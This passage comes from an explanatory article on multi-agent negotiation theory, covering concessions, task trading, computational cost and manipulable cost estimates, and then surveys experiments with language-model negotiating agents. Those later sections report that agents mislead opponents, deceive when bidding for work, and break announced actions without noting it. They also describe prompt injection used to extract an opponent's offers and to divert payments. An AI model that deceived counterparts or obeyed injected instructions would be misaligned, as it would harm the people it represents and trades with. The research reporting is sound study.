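| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | yes | if all utilities are positive | no |
| Egocentric | be worse for the agent making it | yes | yes | no |

None of the seven types of concession passes all three tests. An agent can make weak concessions forever by alternating between two offers, each better for a different opponent.

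Negotiation can deadlock when agents may make only Pareto concessions. In *Errata*, Endriss withdrew his original example and called the question open, but a small example settles it. Three agents have only three possible deals. Agent 1 proposes a deal worth 2, 1 and 3 to agents 1, 2 and 3 respectively, agent 2 proposes one worth 3, 2 and 1, and agent 3 proposes one worth 1, 3 and 2. Each proposal already gives one of the other agents its best possible result, so switching to another deal would hurt that agent. No agent can make a Pareto concession, although they have not reached an agreement.

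Zeuthen's rule for deciding who concedes also becomes unreliable. One natural extension measures an agent's risk by the worst of the other agents' offers. In one of Endriss's examples, agent 1 proposes a deal worth 10, 9 and 9 to agents 1, 2 and 3 respectively, agent 2 proposes one worth 8, 10 and 5, and agent 3 proposes one worth 8, 5 and 10. Agent 1 has the lowest risk, 0.2 compared with 0.5 for the others, so under the rule it must concede. But its offer is already generous, and it would still have the lowest risk if it switched to either of the other deals.

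The one-step protocol extends more easily. Endriss notes that it is still stable and efficient, but he considers only cases where a single agent changes its strategy. A subgroup may still want to leave, as the example of Cara's fourth school shows.

Agents can also take turns instead of conceding simultaneously. In *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, Festen (2018) extends the two-agent turn-taking protocol to larger groups while trying to keep it fair to every participant.

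### Reallocating tasks by small trades

Large groups could avoid negotiating over everything at once by making a series of smaller trades. Each agent starts with its own tasks and accepts any trade, possibly including a payment, that leaves it better off. Tuomas Sandholm classified these trades in 1998. In the simplest, one agent passes a single task to another, as in the Contract Net.

Agents that trade one task at a time can fail to reach an efficient allocation. Suppose two postmen each have two letters for different addresses at the far end of a 5 km road. If one postman hands over a single letter, he still has to walk the road to deliver the other, so the trade saves nothing. If he hands over both letters together, in a cluster trade, he saves a 10 km round trip. With *n* postmen in this position, single-letter trades leave them walking *n* times as far as necessary.

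Other situations require a swap. Suppose each postman has one letter for the east of town and one for the west, and each bag holds only two letters. Neither can take a third, but they can exchange letters so that one walks only east and the other only west.

Some trades need three agents. In Endriss's example, three agents sit in a circle, and each holds its second choice of three items. The agent on its left holds its favourite, and the agent on its right holds its least favourite. In any exchange between two of them, one would get its least favourite item, so it would refuse. If every agent passes its item to the right, all three get their favourites.

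Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) show in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* that when agents can pay each other, some set of payments makes a trade attractive to everyone involved exactly when the trade raises the sum of their utilities. The number of possible allocations is finite, so a series of such trades must end. It can end only at an allocation with the highest possible sum, because otherwise one more trade could move the agents directly to a better one. The agents therefore reach the highest sum whatever trades they make first, as long as the rules allow trades of any size.

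Almost any restriction on the trades removes this guarantee. For any trade that does not split into two separate trades between different agents, Endriss and colleagues construct utilities that make the allocation after the trade the best and the allocation before it the second best. From the second best, any other trade would lower the sum of utilities or leave it the same, so the agents can reach the best allocation only through this trade. Sandholm had proved a similar result but did not exclude trades that split, an omission Endriss and colleagues corrected. They also showed that the problem remains when agents only distinguish between good and bad bundles.

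Agents can reach the best allocation by trading one item at a time if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Whenever the allocation is not the best possible, some item is worth more to another agent than to its owner, and that agent can buy it. The same is true of task sharing when costs are modular. In the carpool, one parent can hand over the trip to X without changing the cost of any other trip.

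Without payments, the agents may not reach the highest sum. An agent will not give up an item worth 4 to it because someone else values it at 7. Endriss and colleagues show that trades that help at least one agent and hurt nobody still lead to a Pareto-optimal allocation, but again the agents may need trades of any size. If each item is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent and values add up, single-item trades are enough to reach the highest sum, even without payments.

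These results assume that the agents find every worthwhile trade and agree to it. As Endriss and colleagues acknowledge, agents with private utilities may miss some trades by understating their interest to get a better price.

### How much do the agents have to compute?

Two agents with *m* tasks between them can divide the tasks in 2ᵐ ways, which is more than a billion when *m* = 30. With *n* agents, there are *nᵐ* ways. With two agents and subadditive costs, all-or-nothing deals avoid this search, because the formula for the lottery needs only three costs.

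But even one of these costs can be hard to calculate. In the postmen domain, finding the shortest round trip through a set of addresses is the travelling-salesman problem, which is NP-hard. This means that a method whose running time grew only polynomially with the number of addresses would give similarly fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The calculation is easy when the roads form a tree, because the shortest round trip is twice the total length of the roads the postman needs. Postmen's costs on a tree are also concave.

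Forming groups can be hard even when every individual cost is known. *Forming Efficient Agent Groups for Completing Complex Tasks* (Manisterski, David and colleagues, 2006) studies jobs that each consist of several subtasks and pay a fixed amount. Each agent can do one subtask at a time, and the payment for a job must cover the costs of the group that does it. Choosing the most profitable set of jobs is NP-hard. With *M* jobs, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor much smaller than *M* of the best, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

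Choosing the jobs is the hard part, because once they are fixed, a standard matching algorithm quickly finds the cheapest assignment of agents to subtasks. Manisterski and colleagues therefore try every set of jobs, which is practical when there are only a few, even if there are many agents. They also prove that when agents are self-interested and have private costs, no protocol for the general problem can always find the best assignment while keeping every agent willing to take part and balancing its payments.

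Communication can also limit the size of a group. Iyer and Huhns (2009), in *Negotiation criteria for multiagent resource allocation*, report that the effort of arranging a deal grows with the square of the number of agents if it depends on the number of pairs, and exponentially if it depends on the number of subgroups. Ten agents form 45 pairs but 1,013 subgroups of two or more.

These costs can make smaller groups preferable. In theory, merging two groups never reduces their total saving when costs are subadditive, but the merged group has a harder routing problem, which agents with limited computing power may solve badly. Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied agents that have to pay for computation. According to Yagodnick and Rosenschein, the groups Sandholm and Lesser predict differ significantly from those that fully rational agents would form.

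### When costs are only estimates

An agent that cannot find the shortest route can use a heuristic, a quick method that usually finds a reasonable one. But the honesty theorems rely on properties of the exact costs, and estimated costs may lack those properties.

For example, suppose a post office stands on a straight road. Agent 1 has a letter for an address 20 km to the east, and Agent 2 has two letters, for addresses 3 km to the west and 8 km to the east. A straight road is a tree, so the true costs are concave and an agent should never gain from a decoy. Suppose the mechanism estimates each cost by assuming that the postman always walks to the nearest remaining address.

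If both agents are honest, the estimates are exact: 40 km for agent 1, 22 km for agent 2 and 46 km for the combined job. Agent 1 does everything with probability ½ + (40 − 22)/92, or about 0.696, and expects to walk 32 km.

Now agent 1 adds a decoy letter for an address 2 km to the east. Its own estimate stays at 40 km, but in the combined job the heuristic sends the postman 2 km east, back to the address in the west, and then east again, a total of 50 km. Agent 1's probability of having to do the job falls to 0.68. If it does have to, it ignores the decoy and walks 46 km, so its expected distance is only 31.28 km. Agent 1 benefits from the lie because the decoy makes the heuristic perform badly.

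VCG payments have a similar weakness, because the case for honesty assumes that the mechanism finds the best plan, which a heuristic may miss.

Designers can preserve the result about decoys by choosing concave cost estimates. On a map with loops, for instance, the agents could agree on a tree of roads that reaches every address and calculate all costs as if there were no other roads. Under an all-or-nothing deal between two agents, a decoy then can't lower the liar's probability of doing the job, and it doesn't change how far the liar would actually have to walk.

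But these estimates can be far too high. If the tree leaves out the road between the post office and address 7 on the 8 km ring, that address appears to be 7 km away instead of 1 km. An agent with a letter for that address could then accept a deal that seems to save work but makes the agent walk farther than it would alone.

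## Do software agents that have been built behave as the theory assumes?

One argument in the 1990s for applying game theory to software was that a program is literally a strategy, whereas people improvise. Companies now build many negotiating agents on large language models, programs that generate replies using patterns learned from huge amounts of text. The designer gives such an agent written instructions, called a prompt, instead of a rule for every possible offer. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart already uses such agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

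### Programs and people in early test beds

Researchers at Harvard and Bar-Ilan universities developed a game called Colored Trails to study how agents and people negotiate. Each player has to cross a board of coloured squares and must hand in a chip of the same colour to move onto a square. Players who lack the right chips can trade. In *Colored Trails*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues compare the chips to skills and a path across the board to a complex task.

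In one of their experiments, one player made a single offer and the other accepted or refused it. They recorded 192 games between people and used them to estimate how much people care about their own gain, the joint gain and fairness. They then built an agent that used these estimates to choose its offers. They compared it with an agent that made the equilibrium offer, which is the best deal for itself that leaves the other player no worse off, and with an agent that proposed the deal with the highest product of gains. Each agent played 21 games against people:

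| Agent's method | Total reward | Offers accepted | Offers refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model of people | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Highest product of gains | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Equilibrium offer | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The equilibrium agent followed the theory but did worst because people did not follow it. They turned down many offers that would have left them no worse off, probably because they thought the offers were unfair. Only ten people took part in this stage, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2010) also reports that people cooperated more when they traded chips than when they saw the same choices as a table of payoffs.

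In the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010, programs negotiate with each other, typically by exchanging offers on several issues without knowing each other's preferences. The organisers usually supply the utility functions and the entrants write the strategies as code, so the assumptions that each agent has a utility function and follows a strategy are true by design.

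It is harder to say whether language models behave as the theory assumes. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models, and programs that use Bayesian statistics in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian programs gained the most, although other players often refused their aggressive offers. People and language models had similar total gains within their own groups but traded in different ways.

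### Do language models have consistent preferences?

An agent that maximises a consistent utility never accepts a deal that is worse for it than no deal. Liang and Xu tested this in negotiations between a seller, which makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer, which resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two bargain over the quantity and the total payment for up to ten rounds, and each has a known discount factor that reduces its payoff with every round. The prompts contain all of this information and an instruction to refuse any deal that would lose the agent money.

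In 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. The table compares their results with the equilibrium for fully rational agents. It gives profit as a share of the highest possible total, before discounting.

| Models | Deals reached | Average rounds | Profit | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
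| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

Most of the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that do not reason through a problem before answering. In 109 of the 138 cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The stronger models almost never made this mistake.

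Even the strongest models took more than twice as many rounds as the equilibrium requires. The most profitable quantity is 80 units if demand is high and 40 if it is low. In equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer only a high-demand buyer will accept, so the reply reveals whether demand is high or low. The models instead opened with offers averaging 60.5 units, which suits neither kind of buyer. After discounting, the agents kept 66% of the possible profit, compared with 96% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test, since a round between programs takes only seconds.

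Patience also affected the agents' split less than the theory predicts. When the discount factor was 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, buyers got 40% of the profit instead of the 13% that the equilibrium gives them. When the factors were reversed, they got 71% instead of 91%. In Rubinstein's theory, the division depends only on how the players value time and who moves first, but here it also depended on the model. With the same payoffs, the buyer's average share was 38% when GPT-5.2 played both sides and 91% when Qwen3-Max did.

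Another test of consistency is whether an agent does worse when it has more options, since it can always ignore the extra ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, and pay for one of their proposals. Each customer wants certain items and amenities, and a purchase that lacks even one of them is worth nothing. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

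When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But with an ordinary text search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is that the agents favoured whichever proposal arrived first. Across the models, they chose it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. This habit leads to a worse deal when a better proposal arrives later. It also rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of offering better terms. The study tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer agents may compare offers more carefully.

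### A strategy that the designer cannot read

A language model with fixed settings has a strategy in the formal sense, because it gives each possible reply some probability after any exchange of messages, and game theory allows strategies to be random. But nobody can determine this strategy from the prompt, and the designer can discover it only by running many trials. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's standards meeting also requires the companies to know which strategy they are recommending and to be able to build it.

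Prompts do influence results on average. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated 180,098 times over furniture prices, rental contracts and job contracts. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in the journal *PNAS*, and Liang and Xu give its final size as 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

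Vaccaro and colleagues scored each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm prompts gained more overall because they reached more deals, but when they reached a deal over a rental or job contract, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal but were less likely to reach one.

A designer must also consider how an opponent's messages could affect the agent. "Inject+Voss", one of the best entries at claiming value, got opposing agents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. It used prompt injection, which means writing a message that the other agent treats as an instruction. Game theory allows a message to inform an agent but not to change its instructions. In the Microsoft market, similar attacks by businesses often diverted all payments made by agents based on GPT-4o and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was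 almost unaffected.

Designers can regain some of the predictability of ordinary programs by letting code make the important decisions. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking whether a deal is profitable before an agent can accept it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, mention a 2024 design that goes further by having code set the price and the language model write only the message. The 1990s argument applies to the code in such an agent, but not to the model's messages.

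### Lies that do not pay

In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory, agents lie only when it raises their utility, so a mechanism that removes this gain stops them from lying. Language models do not always lie for gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of agents haggle over cheap groceries. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal could always help both.

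Both agents sent a message and a price at the same time in each of up to six rounds. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied whether each agent knew the other's limit. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself 80 times under each of four conditions, making 1,600 negotiations in total. GPT-5.2 then scored the agents' honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 1 for claims that were misleading but technically true.

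The table covers the cases where only one agent knew the other's limit. The shares are percentages of the total gain available from trade.

| Model | Share of an uninformed buyer | Share of an uninformed seller | Honesty of the informed seller | Honesty of the informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
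| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed agents misled their opponents but still got the smaller share of the gain, although standard theory predicts that they should get most of it. The uninformed agents opened with prices beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, then made concessions. The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything.

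A second judge, GLM 5.2, found outright lies more often than GPT-5.2 did, so the exact honesty scores are uncertain, but the price results do not depend on a judge. The newest models that bargained were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5; Claude Fable 5 served only as an additional judge.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports something similar for agents that bid against each other for work. The agents deceived at a rate above 0.84 when their instructions did not mention deception, and explicit permission made them deceive more without raising their success rate. These results suggest that an incentive-compatible mechanism may not be enough to produce honest reports, since agents that deceive without gaining from it might still do so under such a mechanism. The experiments did not use one, so they do not show whether a model would report honestly if its prompt explained that honesty was its best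 strategy.

Training an agent for profit can make it less honest and more successful. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the reward. When the opponent did not know its limit, a trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain, and a trained seller raised it by 35% to 47%. One version of the trained seller charged more than the buyer's limit on average, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it reached fewer deals, and the combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

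### Stronger agents against weaker ones

The postmen have different letters but the same ability to negotiate. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods to examine what happens when agents differ in ability. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with each other without asking anyone for approval. The company ran the market four times and carried out the deals from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

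In two of the other runs, people's agents were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12, so these differences are large. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

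The participants did not notice the difference. They rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic compares its price results with earlier findings on the effect of model size. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) noted that few studies examined how an agent's ability affects its results in realistic negotiations between consumers and businesses.

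Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had requested. Prompts did matter in the MIT competition, but competitors there tested and refined detailed instructions, while Anthropic's participants gave theirs in interviews of less than ten minutes. Those interviews also gave the agents an incomplete picture of what people valued. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard that the owner already had.

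A more capable model is not always the better bargainer. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 did bargain better than the less capable GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 buyers got 52% of the profit from GPT-5-mini sellers, while GPT-5-mini buyers got 35% from GPT-5.2 sellers. But in 1,440 negotiations between leading models from different companies, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit as a seller, although it was Alibaba's most capable model in the study.

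### What makes an agent keep an agreement?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that someone enforces public commitments. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, behave without enforcement. The models played six games with three to five players. In one game, players decide how many fish to take from a lake whose stock collapses if they take too many in total.

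Each model saw an announced action for every player, including itself, and then privately chose its own action. On average, the models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios. In most of these cases, their written reasoning did not mention that they were breaking a promise.

That figure does not measure betrayal, because the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never chose to promise anything, and some departures did not harm the group. The models also behaved roughly as game theory predicts when promises are not binding. In the games with two possible actions, when departing from the announcement was profitable, they did so more than 70% of the time.

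Agreements are easiest to enforce when software controls what the agents exchange. In some versions of Colored Trails, the game transfers the chips as soon as the players agree. In others, each player has to send its own chips, so it can break the agreement. A negotiation platform cannot control whether a courier delivers a parcel as promised.

Holding agents to every agreement can also be wasteful. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied contracts that an agent may leave by paying a penalty set in advance. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, groups their work on levels of commitment with studies of agents that have limited computing power and so may sign a contract before they have worked out all their alternatives.

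Suppose a courier accepts a job that will bring a profit of 3 to the courier and 4 to the customer. A second customer then offers a job that would bring the courier a profit of 9, and the courier cannot do both. If the first contract is binding, the courier must turn down the second job. If the courier can leave for a penalty of 5, it keeps 9 − 5 = 4 and the first customer receives 5, so both do better. Any penalty between 4 and 6 makes both better off. A lower penalty would leave the first customer worse off, and a higher one would keep the courier in the less valuable job.

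The penalties for lying and for breaking a deal after a coin toss only had to be large enough to deter. An exit penalty also has to be small enough that an agent will pay it when leaving is worthwhile. If both sides might receive better offers, each may delay leaving, hoping the other will leave first and pay the penalty.

Current agent protocols provide only some of this enforcement. Bansal and colleagues describe two from Google. Agent2Agent lets agents communicate directly, and the Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" for agents' payments. A signed mandate can help show whether a user authorised a purchase, but it cannot establish that a courier delivered a parcel or that an agent declared all its tasks.

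Anthropic writes that the policy and legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf do not yet exist. Its participants were colleagues who met to hand over the goods, so they had reasons to honour the deals that strangers might lack. Kraus preferred protocols without money partly because secure payment systems take resources to maintain.

### Are encounters really isolated?

Most of these experiments start each negotiation afresh, so they satisfy the assumption of isolated encounters by design. Vaccaro and colleagues list this as a limitation of their competition. The assumption fails when a company's agent buys from the same suppliers every month, because a supplier can remember a broken promise and refuse the next deal.

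Earlier work on software agents used such memories. In another Colored Trails study, agents tracked how often each opponent had offered helpful trades and kept its agreements, and they gave less weight to older behavior. Kraus describes a scheme for servers that must agree on where to store new data. The servers first announce their private information, and the group punishes any server it catches lying.

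Memory alone may not make language models honest. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what agents in a sustainability game announced for their next turn with what they then did. Their actions differed from their announcements in 44% of cases without permission to lie and in 65% with it. Letting agents remember their neighbours hardly changed the overall rates, although it made direct betrayals, already rare, less likely. Some mismatches may have been changes of plan rather than lies.

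### Haggling over prices and sharing tasks

The experiments with language models mostly concern prices and contracts. The incentives to lie are different when agents share tasks, because a postman who hides a letter from the other agents still has to deliver it. We therefore cannot use the honesty scores from haggling to estimate how often a language model would hide a task.

Colored Trails is closer to task sharing, but it also differs from the postmen's problem. Its players trade the resources they need for their own paths and cannot take over each other's paths. Usually, at least one player cannot reach its goal alone.

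None of these experiments asked language models to declare a list of tasks or to accept a lottery over who does all the work. Task sharing would test different abilities, because an agent has to calculate whether hiding a letter would benefit it. A model that habitually makes misleading claims could hide the letter even when this loses it money. A model that does the calculation might declare every letter on the ring road but hide one on the star with four roads.
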